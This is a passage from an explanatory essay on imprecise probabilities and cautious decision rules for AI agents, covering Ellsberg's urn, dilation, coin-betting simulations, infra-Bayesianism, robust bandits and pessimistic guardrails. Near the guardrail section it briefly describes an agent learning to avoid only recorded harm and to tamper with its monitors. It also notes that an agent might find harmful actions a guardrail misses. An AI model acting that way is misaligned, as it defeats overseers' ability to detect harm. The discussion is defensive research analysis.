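|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1/3 | 2/3 | "Blue or yellow" |
| The ball is yellow | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| The ball is not yellow | 1/3 | 0 | "Red or yellow" |

The last row follows from conditioning each distribution in her credal set on the report. If λ is the original probability of blue, the probability of red given "not yellow" is (1/3) / (1/3 + λ). This is 1 if the urn has no blue balls and 1/3 if it has 60, so the probability of blue after this report ranges from 0 to 2/3. Before the report she strictly prefers "blue or yellow", yet she knows that she will not prefer it after either report. A precise Bayesian cannot be in this position, because she prefers "blue or yellow" beforehand only if λ is above 1/3, and then she still thinks blue is more likely than red after hearing "not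 yellow".

A maxmin chooser who does not look ahead can lose money. Suppose she holds the bet on "red or yellow" and pays $10 to exchange it for "blue or yellow". If she then learns that the ball is not yellow, she pays another $10 to change back, and has spent $20 to hold the bet she began with. If the ball is yellow, she has spent $10 even though her original bet would also have won.

A person who foresees the second exchange avoids the loss by refusing the first. But she then cannot get what she most wants, which is to hold "blue or yellow" whatever the report is. The report reduces the lower expectation of her position from about $67 to about $33, so she would pay up to $33 not to hear it.

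### Repairing the reversal

One fix is to restrict which credal sets people may have. In 2003, the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider required sets to be *rectangular*, meaning that any probability for the news can combine with any probability for what follows it. In the urn, the probability of yellow runs from 0 to 2/3, and the probability of red given "not yellow" runs from 1/3 to 1. A rectangular set must include every combination of the two, including one that makes red certain and another that gives it a probability of 1/9. In this larger set, the lowest probability of "blue or yellow" is 0, while that of "red or yellow" is still 1/3, so she prefers "red or yellow" both before and after the report. She is now consistent, but she no longer makes Ellsberg's choice in this pair, and her set contains distributions that contradict her knowledge that exactly 30 balls are red.

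Another repair, developed by Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff, changes how people update. A person conditions only some of the distributions, selected so that her original plan remains the best. If she planned to bet on "blue or yellow", she might keep only the distributions with at least 30 blue balls. After "not yellow", the lowest probability is then 1/2 for blue and 1/3 for red, so she keeps to her plan. However, two people with the same evidence could end up with different beliefs because they had planned different bets. She also has little evidence for discarding an urn with no blue balls, since a third of the draws from it would not be yellow. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents, also preserves the original plan, but with an update rule that accounts for what the agent would have received if the news had been different.

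She can also keep her beliefs as they are and commit herself to the plan. A developer could do this by publishing, before a test, which results would stop a release, and giving an outsider the power to enforce that. The developer would then not be free to respond to anything the plan did not cover. If the test revealed a harm that nobody had imagined, the developer might have good reason to want a different plan.

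### When any evidence widens the range

*Dilation* occurs when learning new evidence widens a range of probabilities, whatever the evidence turns out to be. Suppose a person's probability for some claim ranges from 10% to 80%. A friend who knows whether the claim is true tosses a fair coin out of sight. The friend says "match" if the coin landed heads and the claim is true, or tails and the claim is false, and "mismatch" otherwise.

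Before the friend speaks, her probability of heads is exactly 50%. If she hears "match", the coin landed heads only if the claim is true, so her probability of heads ranges from 10% to 80%. If she hears "mismatch", it ranges from 20% to 90%. She knew in advance that either word would replace her exact probability with a wide range.

Suppose she can buy a ticket for $40 that pays $100 on heads. Before her friend's report, the ticket is worth $10 more than its price. Afterwards, its lower expectation, net of the price, is −$30 or −$20, so she refuses it if she follows maxmin. She would therefore pay up to $10 to avoid hearing the report. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain assumptions, free information never lowers an expected-utility maximiser's expected utility, so a precise Bayesian has no such reason to avoid the report.

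The same thing could happen in the release decision. Suppose the developer knows that *p* is exactly 3%, so releasing with safeguards is worth 1.76. A new test flags half of all systems, but nobody knows whether a flag indicates danger or safety. After either result, the probability of catastrophe ranges from 0 to 6%, and the lower expectation of releasing with safeguards falls to −4.48. A maxmin developer would therefore delay whatever the result, and would prefer not to run the test. It would not have this reason to avoid a test with known error rates.

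Critics regard dilation as a sign that credal sets are flawed, because the report seems unrelated to the coin. Pedersen and Wheeler reply that dilation cannot occur if the evidence and the event are independent under every distribution in the set. In the example, the report and the coin are independent only if the claim has a probability of exactly 50%. At any other value, "match" is evidence about the coin, but she does not know whether it favors heads or tails. The two ranges also don't show that, under each distribution, the probabilities of heads after the two possible reports average to 50%.

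This defence makes the wider range look reasonable, but it works less well for someone who pays to stay ignorant. If she can commit, before her friend speaks, to buying the ticket, she has no reason to avoid the report. The philosopher Henry Kyburg avoided dilation altogether by always using the most precise estimate available, but this rule conflicts with conditioning on all the evidence.

### Ranges that never narrow

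A credal set can also fail to respond to evidence at all, which is the belief inertia described earlier. Statisticians often describe beliefs about a coin of unknown bias with a *beta distribution*, written Beta(*a*, *b*), which predicts the next toss as though the person had already seen *a* heads and *b* tails. If a person's credal set contains every beta distribution, some of them predict as though she had already seen a billion tails. A run of 100 heads barely changes those, so her range for the probability of heads on the next toss is still 0 to 1. As Peden and colleagues explain, a narrower range has the same problem if the distributions at its ends don't change with the evidence.

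She can learn if the set excludes the distributions that evidence moves least. If the set runs from Beta(1, 99) to Beta(99, 1), her probability of heads initially ranges from 1% to 99%, and after 100 heads in a row it ranges from 50.5% to 99.5%. But how quickly she learns depends on the choice of 99, and she began with no evidence about the coin that would justify choosing 99 over 9 or 999.

Philosophers disagree about how serious the problems with updating imprecise beliefs are. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that inertia, where new evidence fails to narrow a person's range of probabilities, is not an issue for a large class of imprecise beliefs. Kim (2016), in *A dilemma for the imprecise bayesian*, finds serious faults in two candidate rules for updating such beliefs. One rule sometimes forces a person to change her range without new evidence, and the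 other can leave her with a very precise belief when her evidence is too weak to support it.

### Betting on an unknown coin

Even sets of probabilities that do respond to evidence may respond too slowly to be useful. Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis (2024), in *The Ambiguity Dilemma for Imprecise Bayesians*, tested this with computer players betting on a coin of unknown bias. In each game, a player sees four new tosses and then decides whether to bet on the fifth. A random number δ between 0 and 1 works like the price of a ticket that pays 1 on heads. A player who bets on heads gains 1 − δ if right and loses δ if wrong, a player who bets on tails gains δ if right and loses 1 − δ if wrong, and a player who abstains gets 0. Players remember all earlier tosses.

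The precise player, called Stan, starts with a Beta(1, 1) prior, so he treats heads and tails as equally likely at first, and he maximises expected payoff. The imprecise players start with a set of priors and use nine decision rules. Each test lasts 1,000 games, with the probability of heads fixed at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. All players face the same tosses and prices.

Stan made higher average profits than the imprecise players. Some matched Stan at particular biases, but none did better, and Stan's advantage was clearest when the coin strongly favoured one side. A wider set represents the player's ignorance better but leads to worse bets, a trade-off the researchers call the *ambiguity dilemma*.

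*A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions* (Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that uses the same game, reports the following averages for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The imprecise players' sets run from Beta(1, 99) to Beta(99, 1). The Optimist and the Pessimist use Hurwicz's rule; the Optimist gives the worst case a weight of 0.25, and the Pessimist gives it 0.75.

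| Player | Bets on heads | Bets on tails | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stan | 899 | 101 | 0 |
| Optimist | 869 | 131 | 0 |
| Minimax regret | 856 | 119 | 25 |
| Pessimist | 850 | 112 | 38 |
| Maxmin | 830 | 93 | 77 |

A player who knew the bias would bet on heads whenever δ was below 0.9, or about 900 times, so Stan comes very close to the ideal. The maxmin player abstains whenever δ falls inside its range, which has a 94% chance of happening in the first game. These rules imply that over 1,000 games the maxmin player gives up about 8 of the 410 units that a fully informed player would expect to win, or 2%. About half of that loss comes in the first 20 games, when it gives up nearly half of the available profit.

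Caution did not protect the imprecise players from losing money overall either. *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, an essay by Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis about their original study, reports that Stan avoided net losses better than any of them. Every player lost some bets, and those who often abstained had won less beforehand to cover the losses.

The Optimist's results suggest that slow learning, rather than the use of ranges, hurts performance. In this game, the Optimist bets on heads exactly when δ is below the midpoint of its range. A precise Bayesian who started from Beta(50, 50), and so was fairly sure that the coin was nearly fair, would place the same bets and make the same profits. Radzvilas and colleagues acknowledge that biased priors can seriously harm a precise player, and that many possible precise players would do worse than the imprecise ones.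 The simulations therefore show that a flat prior suits this game, but they do not show that precise probabilities lead to better decisions in general.

Stan's prior may also represent ignorance better than the researchers allow. The prior is flat, so in a test of 5,000 tosses it makes every total from 0 to 5,000 heads equally likely. The researchers write that Stan begins almost certain that about half of the tosses will land heads, but that would be true of someone certain that the coin was fair.

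### Other ways of learning

In the follow-up, Radzvilas and colleagues tested whether a different method of learning could avoid the dilemma. *Dempster–Shafer theory*, developed by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, lets a person assign some of her belief to "heads or tails" without dividing it between the two, and has its own rule for combining bodies of evidence. The Dempster–Shafer players started with the same range as the imprecise Bayesians, 1% to 99%. After 24 heads in 25 tosses, an imprecise Bayesian's range for heads is 20% to 98.4%, while a Dempster–Shafer player's is 20.6% to 97.6%. With the coin at 90% heads, the Dempster–Shafer maxmin player abstained 76 times, compared with 77 for the imprecise Bayesian one. The two types of player performed almost identically under every decision rule.

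Peden and colleagues then tested *Alpha Cut*, a rule that removes a distribution if it gave the evidence much less probability than the distribution that gave it the most. With the threshold at 75% of that highest probability, Alpha Cut players using the Optimist rule did no better than ordinary imprecise players. For example, after eight heads in nine tosses and with δ at 0.7, both kinds of player bet on tails. Stan bet on heads, which was the better bet if the coin's true bias was 90%.

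An advantage of Alpha Cut is that even a player who starts with a range from 0 to 1 can learn. In the researchers' version, however, one head raises such a player's range to 75% to 100%, and the range is the same after 200 heads in a row, when Stan's probability is about 99.5%. The player can also contradict itself. After three heads and one tail, its range is about 74% to 98% for heads and 72% to 96% for tails. If tickets on heads and on tails each cost 0.6, it buys both, paying 1.2 for a certain return of 1.

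These faults seem to come from how the researchers applied the rule. Their players set the lower end of each range at 75% of its upper end, separately for heads and for tails. If the players had instead compared how well each possible bias predicted the whole record, 200 heads in a row would have eliminated every bias toward heads below about 99.86%. The tests are therefore stronger evidence against this version of Alpha Cut than against discarding poor predictors in general.

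### What would settle the dispute

No experiment could show whether refusing both of Elga's bets is irrational. His opponents agree that the person ends up $5 worse off than she could have been, but deny that this makes either refusal a mistake. To persuade them, Elga would need to argue that a sequence of choices cannot be irrational if each choice in it is permissible, while they would need to explain why someone who knows in advance that taking both bets guarantees a gain may still refuse both.

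Someone who wants to use a range of probabilities in practice needs to know whether she can foresee her later choices, remember her earlier ones and bind herself to a plan. If she can do all three, she can avoid the losses in Elga's example and the urn example, though she may sometimes have to act against what she would prefer at the time. If she can't do all three, a maxmin chooser who looks ahead still collects Elga's $5 but may pay to avoid information, and a person using maximality may also miss the $5.

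Better simulations could show how often slow learning matters. Players in the coin game see thousands of tosses from a process that never changes, and they can lose at most 1 unit on any bet. Radzvilas and colleagues suggest that imprecise methods might do better when players are unsure whether the process is stable or what outcomes are possible. A fair comparison would include those cases, precise players whose priors are badly wrong, and rare losses large enough to end the game.

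It should also include games in which players learn only by acting. In the coin game, a player who abstains still sees the toss, but a developer that delays never finds out whether its release would have been safe. A developer with Stan's flat prior would start with a 50% probability of catastrophe and would delay, because at that probability releasing with safeguards is worth −96. With no releases to observe, it would never revise the probability and would keep delaying.

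## How cautious rules perform in artificial agents

The players in the coin game always included the coin's true bias among the possibilities they considered, however poor their starting beliefs were. An agent in the real world would usually lack this advantage. Theorists call a learning problem *realizable* when one of the learner's models is exactly right. The strongest guarantees for Bayesian learning depend on this condition, and a learner without the right model can become almost certain of something false.

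### Confident in the wrong model

Suppose the developer asks an agent to estimate *p*, and the agent has only two models, one that puts *p* at 0.1% and one that puts it at 5%. It gives them equal weight at first, then watches 1,000 simulated releases, of which 10 end in catastrophe. The obvious estimate is 1%, but neither model has that value. After updating on these results, the agent considers 0.1% about 43,000 times as likely as 5%. Ten catastrophes had only about one chance in ten million under the 0.1% model, but they were even less likely under the 5% model, and Bayes' rule only compares the models the agent has. The agent therefore advises the developer to release now and expects a value of 8.99. If *p* is really 1%, releasing now is worth −0.10, while releasing with safeguards is worth 5.92.

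Further simulations with the same rate of catastrophe would only make the agent more confident. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) notes that when the true model is not among the candidates and observations are independent draws from the same source, all the weight eventually moves to the candidates with the smallest relative entropy from the truth. If the agent considers only a few models, even the closest one may lead it to choose badly.

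Here the developer could add more values of *p*, but that would not be enough in an open environment. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that the physical world is far more complex than any agent inside it, so a family of models that included an exact description of the world would be too large to use. The problem is worse when the environment contains other agents. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may not itself belong to it. If Alice's strategy is in the class but Bob's is not, Alice is trying to learn about Bob under an assumption that excludes his actual strategy.

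### Hypotheses that leave things open

Infra-Bayesianism is an attempt to build agents that can learn in environments they can't fully model. Vanessa Kosoy and the pseudonymous Diffractor set it out in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), and Brittany Gelb explains the motive at more length in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025). The central idea is that a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so it can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. For example, a hypothesis might specify that a machine pays out between 40% and 80% of the time, but not what determines the rate on a given day. The hypothesis is true if the rate stays within those limits, even if the agent could never model what determines it.

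Each member of the set is a pair. One part is a probability distribution μ over possible histories, multiplied by a scale λ, and the other is a number *b*, called the offset. If *f* is the reward the agent would receive in each history, the pair values it at

λ × E_μ[*f*] + *b*,

where E_μ[*f*] is the expected reward under μ. Before the agent has observed anything, λ is 1 and *b* is 0, so this is just an expected value. The agent judges each policy by its lower expectation, the smallest value that any pair gives it, which at this stage is just the maxmin rule.

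An infra-Bayesian agent can combine hypotheses with or without weights. Suppose *p* is 0.1% under one hypothesis and 5% under another. If the agent weights them equally, it values release with safeguards at the Bayesian average, 2.70. If it uses no weights, it puts both distributions into one set and values the option at its maxmin value, −2.40. The agent can also nest one kind of mixture inside the other. It might use weights for questions where it has good statistics, such as how often customers misuse a product, and no weights for questions where it has none.

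### Carrying forward the branches that did not happen

The pair becomes useful when the agent learns something. For each pair, the agent keeps only the probability that belongs to histories consistent with the observation. It then works out the reward it would have expected from the histories it has just ruled out, and adds that to the offset:

(λμ, *b*) → (λμ restricted to what happened, *b* + λ × the reward expected from what did not).

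Ellsberg's urn illustrates the effect of the offset. Under ordinary conditioning, a maxmin chooser switches from "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow" on hearing that the ball is not yellow. The table shows the infra-Bayesian update after the same report, with a win worth 1. Both bets would have won on yellow, so the offset equals the probability of yellow before the report.

| Blue balls | Probability left on "not yellow" | Offset | Value of "red or yellow" | Value of "blue or yellow" |
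|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 | 0 + 2/3 = 2/3 |
| 30 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 | 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 |
| 60 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The lowest value in the table is 1/3 for "red or yellow" and 2/3 for "blue or yellow", the same as before the report, so she sticks to her plan. She no longer avoids blue because of the urn with no blue balls, since in that urn she would probably have won on yellow. A last step rescales the values so that a reward of 0 everywhere is worth 0 and a reward of 1 everywhere is worth 1, which is already true in this example.

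Her choice now depends on a prize she can no longer win. If neither bet had paid anything on yellow, every offset would be 0, the lowest values would be 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and she would choose red. Much the same objection that Elga made in the case of Sally applies here. Gilboa and Schmeidler published an equivalent rule in 1993, and the new part was combining it with a theory of agents that learn from rewards.

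The update also takes little computation in small problems. It is linear, so a pair that lies between two others before the update still lies between them afterwards. An agent facing the urn could therefore store only the rows for 0 and 60 blue balls.

### Tests on slot machines

In May 2026, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues presented a working infra-Bayesian agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. They built it for *bandit* problems, named after slot machines, in which an agent repeatedly pulls one of several arms and sees what that arm pays. As a check, they first gave the agent a single distribution with ordinary weights, and it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent on four different machines.

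Aryal and colleagues then tried a machine whose payout rates could change at every pull, for reasons the agent did not know. The first arm paid 1 unit between 30% and 70% of the time, and the second between 40% and 80%. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4 per pull. It lost at most 0.3 per pull compared with the better arm, whereas an agent that always pulled the first arm could lose 0.5. But the Bayesian agents it was compared with were each certain of one extreme combination of rates. They acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed rates would also pull the second arm, because it would expect an average of 0.6 from that arm and 0.5 from the first. The test shows that a Bayesian's choice depends on its prior, which the intervals do not determine, but it gives no reason to expect a Bayesian with a sensible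 prior to do worse.

Another test used Newcomb's problem, in which the agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1. A predictor has already put $10 in the closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box. Similar situations arise when others anticipate an agent's policy, as human drivers may do with a self-driving car. If the predictor's accuracy is α, taking only the closed box earns 10α on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α. The agent correctly took only the closed box whenever the accuracy was above 55%. However, the agent knew the accuracy and the payoffs in advance, so this test involved no ambiguity about them.

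In the most informative experiment, the agent chose between two arms, one of which could be a trap. One arm gave a reward of 1 unit 70% of the time and the other 30% of the time, and the agent did not know which was which. In the "safe" world, neither arm carried any further risk. In the "risky" world, the 70% arm could also cause a catastrophe that lost the agent 1,000 units. Judging by the reported losses, each pull of the trap had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each run lasted 100 pulls. The infra-Bayesian agent used ordinary weights for which arm was better, but combined the safe and risky worlds in an unweighted mixture. The Bayesian agents gave the risky world a prior probability, and the greedy ones always pulled the arm with the highest expected reward. Regret in the table is how far an agent fell short of the best policy for someone who knew the true world.

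| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one whose prior was badly wrong. The misinformed Bayesian seems to have kept pulling the trap until a catastrophe occurred, since 100 pulls at 1% each give a 63% chance of at least one. Making it less greedy hardly helped. A version using *Thompson sampling*, which picks a model at random according to its current weight and acts as though it were true, still had a catastrophe in 64.5% of runs.

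In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, almost the worst possible. The better arm yields 0.4 more reward per pull, so the agent would have to pull the worse arm 99 times out of 100 to reach that figure. The agent treated a high reward as a sign of a trap and avoided the arm that gave it. The worse arm behaves identically in safe and risky worlds, so pulling it gave the agent no evidence that it could be less cautious. A developer that always delays likewise never gathers such evidence.

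If the risky world has probability *q*, the better-paying arm has an expected reward of 0.7 − 10*q*, compared with 0.3 for the other, so a greedy Bayesian avoids the better-paying arm whenever *q* is above 4%. Even a prior of 10% would have made the Bayesian cautious, though it would have been a very poor estimate in a population where 99% of worlds were risky. The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage therefore depends on the Bayesian having a prior that is both wrong and below 4%. Such priors are possible, and a developer with a commercial interest in a low estimate might well have one. The experiment does not address the original problem of misspecification, because the misinformed Bayesian had considered the true kind of world and given it a probability of 1%. Testing misspecification would require a world that neither agent had modelled.

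Aryal and colleagues describe their agent as a proof of concept. It handles a finite number of outcomes, small sets of hypotheses, and problems in which one pull does not affect the next.

### Learning what is guaranteed

The experiments leave open whether an agent with unweighted sets can learn in larger problems. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) proposed a setting, now called *robust bandits*, in which such an agent can be proved to learn. The learner has a class of hypotheses, each of which assigns a credal set to every arm. In each round, the learner picks an arm, an adversary picks any distribution from the set that the true hypothesis assigns to that arm, and the learner sees an outcome drawn from that distribution. The adversary may change its choice every round and may base it on the learner's past behaviour.

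In Kosoy's example, a learner sets a city's traffic lights each day. Residents of one neighbourhood make a fairly constant number of leisure trips, but whether they go to the beach or the cinema depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights. The learner can estimate the total number of trips from experience, but it treats the split between the two destinations as the adversary's choice and doesn't try to predict it.

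If *V*\* is the highest reward per round that the learner could guarantee itself if it knew the true hypothesis, its regret after *T* rounds is

*R*ₜ = *T* × *V*\* − the total reward it expects to receive.

This benchmark is easier to meet than the usual one. In the test with changing payout rates, the highest guaranteed reward is 0.4. If the arms really paid 0.7 and 0.4, an agent that always pulled the second arm would have no regret by this measure, although it would earn 0.3 less per pull than an agent that always pulled the first. Appel and Kosoy defend the weaker benchmark because learners sometimes cannot meet the stronger one. In some problems with several steps per episode, any learner's regret against the best action in hindsight grows exponentially with the number of steps. They add that a learner with low regret on every hypothesis can do better than the worst case. If the environment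 also fits a more favourable hypothesis, the learner will earn about as much as that hypothesis guarantees. This helps only if the class includes the favourable hypothesis.

Appel and Kosoy prove that regret can grow as slowly as roughly the square root of *T*, both for linear versions of the traffic problem and for learning in environments with a finite number of states. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero. For the environments with states, the best earlier bound grew as *T* to the power 2/3. Over a million episodes, ignoring other factors, the earlier bound is 10,000 and the new one is 1,000. Their method resembles a betting market in which each hypothesis has an imaginary bettor, and the learner sets its forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever the outcome. If the forecasts kept falling outside the limits set by a true hypothesis, its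 bettor would keep making money. No bettor can keep winning for ever, so the forecasts cannot stay outside those limits for long. Another bettor wins whenever the learner is too optimistic about its rewards.

That method can take far too long to run. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak found one that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For each arm, their learner keeps a region of outcomes that it has reason to treat as possible. It plays the arm whose worst outcome within its region is best, and enlarges the region when the average result falls clearly outside it. Each enlargement is large, so only a few can occur. Their first version had regret of about *T* to the power 2/3, and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra improved this to the square root of *T*, which is the best any learner can achieve, apart from logarithmic factors.

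The result applies when the arms and the outcomes each form a geometric ball and each hypothesis consists of linear constraints. Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so nobody knows a polynomial-time method and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Such changes include replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list), letting the arms form a general polytope, and allowing slightly more complicated constraints. In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is easy but learning is still hard. An older algorithm works well for a short list of arms, such as the three options in the release decision. The difficulty arises when there are too many options to try one by one.

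Robust bandits relax realizability without removing it, since the class must still contain a hypothesis that correctly describes part of the environment. A sceptic can reply that a partial description accurate enough to guide a capable agent might need nearly as much detail as a full one. The bounds also assume that the learner can safely try different actions. They grow with the gap between the best and worst possible rewards, so a potential loss of 1,000 units makes them much weaker. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, point out that no regret bound is possible for environments in general, because they may contain traps, where a single mistake is permanent.

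### Blocking actions on the most pessimistic plausible theory

If mistakes are permanent, an alternative is to check each action before the agent takes it. Bengio and colleagues study a guardrail that does this by estimating the probability of harm under rival theories of the world. They assume that one theory is correct, but nobody knows which. If the guardrail combines the theories' estimates, the correct one may be outweighed. If it uses the highest estimate, it never underestimates the probability of harm, but one far-fetched theory can block every action. Their guardrail therefore ignores theories that the evidence has made implausible.

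The system ranks its theories by posterior weight, which is their probability given all the data so far. It keeps a theory if that theory's weight is at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. It rejects the action if the highest probability of harm among the theories it keeps is above a threshold *C*. The table gives an invented example for one proposed action.

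| Theory | Posterior weight | Share of the weight so far | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 100% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 33% | 0.5% |
| C | 9% | 9.1% | 3% |
| D | 1% | 1% | 40% |

A Bayesian average puts the probability of harm at 0.88%, so a system with a 1% threshold would allow the action. With α at 5%, the guardrail keeps theories A to C, estimates the probability of harm at 3% and rejects the action. With α at 0.5%, it also keeps theory D, and its estimate rises to 40%.

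Suppose that the list of theories is finite or countable, that the true theory is on it with a positive prior probability, and that α is smaller than δ times that prior probability. The theorem then guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the guardrail never underestimates the true probability of harm, for any action at any time. The data need not be independent. The proof uses the fact that the true theory's weight is unlikely ever to fall far below where it began, because that theory generates the data. If the weight began at 10%, the chance that it ever drops below 0.5% is at most 5%. A guardrail with α just under 0.5% therefore has at least a 95% chance of always keeping the true theory. While it does, the highest estimate among the theories it keeps cannot be lower than the true probability.

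The guardrail works less well when an agent considers many theories, because the agent must give most of them a very small prior probability. If the true theory began with a probability of one in a million, the same 95% guarantee requires an α below five in a hundred million. The guardrail must then take into account an enormous number of far-fetched theories, some of which will predict harm from almost any action.

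Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a ten-armed bandit that could explode. Each arm had ten features, and its average reward depended on how many of them matched a hidden pattern. If a single reward exceeded a set limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended, so an agent seeking high rewards tended to choose the most dangerous arms. An episode lasted at most 25 pulls and also ended if the guardrail rejected every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes and compared their guardrail with one that used the Bayesian average and one that was given the hidden pattern.

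With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, and the agent rarely died but earned very little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At values in between, it did about as well as the Bayesian average, with fewer deaths or more reward in some settings and the opposite in others. There were 1,024 possible patterns, all equally likely at the start, so the theorem gave a 95% guarantee only for α below about 0.005%, where the guardrail was almost useless to the agent. At larger values, the guardrail's risk estimates were high enough more often than the theorem guaranteed, but mainly for safer actions. When an action had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated that chance.

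The threshold *C* also needs to be set carefully. When it was 10%, even the guardrail with access to the hidden pattern allowed many deaths, because an agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of dying. Judging a limit on the harm from one action requires knowing how many actions the agent will take.

A cautious guardrail has one advantage over averaging. Suppose one theory predicts actual harm and another predicts what the monitoring system will record as harm. The theories agree as long as the monitoring works, so no data from that period can separate them, and an agent might learn to avoid only recorded harm. With a small enough α, the guardrail probably keeps both theories until the monitoring first fails. If the theory that predicts actual harm counts tampering with the monitors as a harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

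Nobody can yet run this guardrail on a powerful system, because it needs the posterior weights of a vast number of theories and a way to find the most pessimistic plausible one each time the agent acts. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate both, but then the guarantee no longer strictly holds, and the agent proposing the actions might learn to find harmful ones that the approximation fails to flag. Someone must also supply data about what counts as harm.

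### A pessimist with a mentor

Unlike the guardrail, which filters another agent's choices, Cohen and Hutter's agent is cautious in its own choices and does not need a definition of harm. At each step, it adds world models in order of probability until their combined posterior weight exceeds β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. A developer could apply the same rule to the release decision. Suppose the developer gives a weight of 60% to a *p* of 0.1%, 37% to 3%, and 3% to 5%. With β at 95%, the developer ignores the model with a *p* of 5%, values safeguards at 1.76 and uses them. With β at 98%, the developer includes that model and delays.

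An agent this cautious would seldom try anything new, so it also has a mentor, such as a human, who can choose actions for it. The agent learns to predict both the world and the mentor. To decide whether to defer to the mentor, it picks one world model and one mentor model at random, according to their weights, and uses them to calculate the value the mentor would achieve. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

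Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's and that the probability of asking for help falls towards zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. If the mentor chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin, and one yields twice as much reward as the other, the agent comes to favour the better one.

Their safety theorem covers a broad class of events that have never happened. For each such event, the probability that the agent ever causes it for the first time approaches zero as its pessimism parameter β approaches 1. The proof uses a model that matches the true world exactly until the event happens and then predicts no reward ever again. Until then, no observation can favor the true model over this one. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps this model under consideration and treats any action that would cause the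 event as worthless.

This partly addresses unawareness. If no system had ever caused a long blackout, the agent would probably avoid causing the first one, even if its designers had never thought of blackouts. They would not have to list the outcome, estimate its probability or recognise it when it came. But the same reasoning applies to every unprecedented event the agent's models can represent, including good ones. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid the first blackout would also refuse to be the first to cure a disease, unless the mentor took the decisive step. The theorem also gives no protection against a catastrophe caused by the mentor.

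The necessary pessimism can be extreme. The theorem bounds the probability of a first occurrence by (1 − β)/w, where w is the prior weight of the model in which the event ends all reward. If w is one in a million, keeping this bound below 1% requires a β above 0.99999999. Having the mentor make every choice for a long period before the agent begins to act would help, because it would raise the weight of the true model and similar models.

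Like the guardrail, the pessimistic agent is safe only if its class of models contains the truth. Cohen and Hutter can make that assumption nearly harmless by including every computable model of the world, but no computer could then do the calculation. Robust bandits need only a true partial description, but their guarantees cover average reward over many rounds, so they help little if the first catastrophe is irreversible.

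Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could also make their guardrail less overcautious by demonstrating harmless actions. This should work best for tasks that people already know how to do safely. If a developer wants a system to make discoveries beyond any human expert, no mentor could demonstrate the important steps.

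## What forecasts of AI catastrophe can support

The developer's range for *p*, from 0.1% to 5%, has been an assumption so far. A developer that wanted real figures could look up published estimates of *P(doom)*, an informal name for the probability someone assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. These estimates run from well below 1% to the 99.99% given by the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Some of this spread reflects real disagreement, and some arises because the forecasters are answering different questions.

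### One word for several events

Scribner (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Many estimates also have no time frame.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, gives each question a definition and a deadline. It regularly surveys a panel of more than 330 computer scientists, economists, and specialists in AI industry and policy. The institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that the panel also has 60 *superforecasters*, people who made very accurate predictions in earlier geopolitical tournaments. In September 2026, the institute added the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), in which AI models make the forecasts. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*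 (2026) gives results from both the panel and AIRO.

Individuals tend to give higher figures. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gives his estimate in the essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026).

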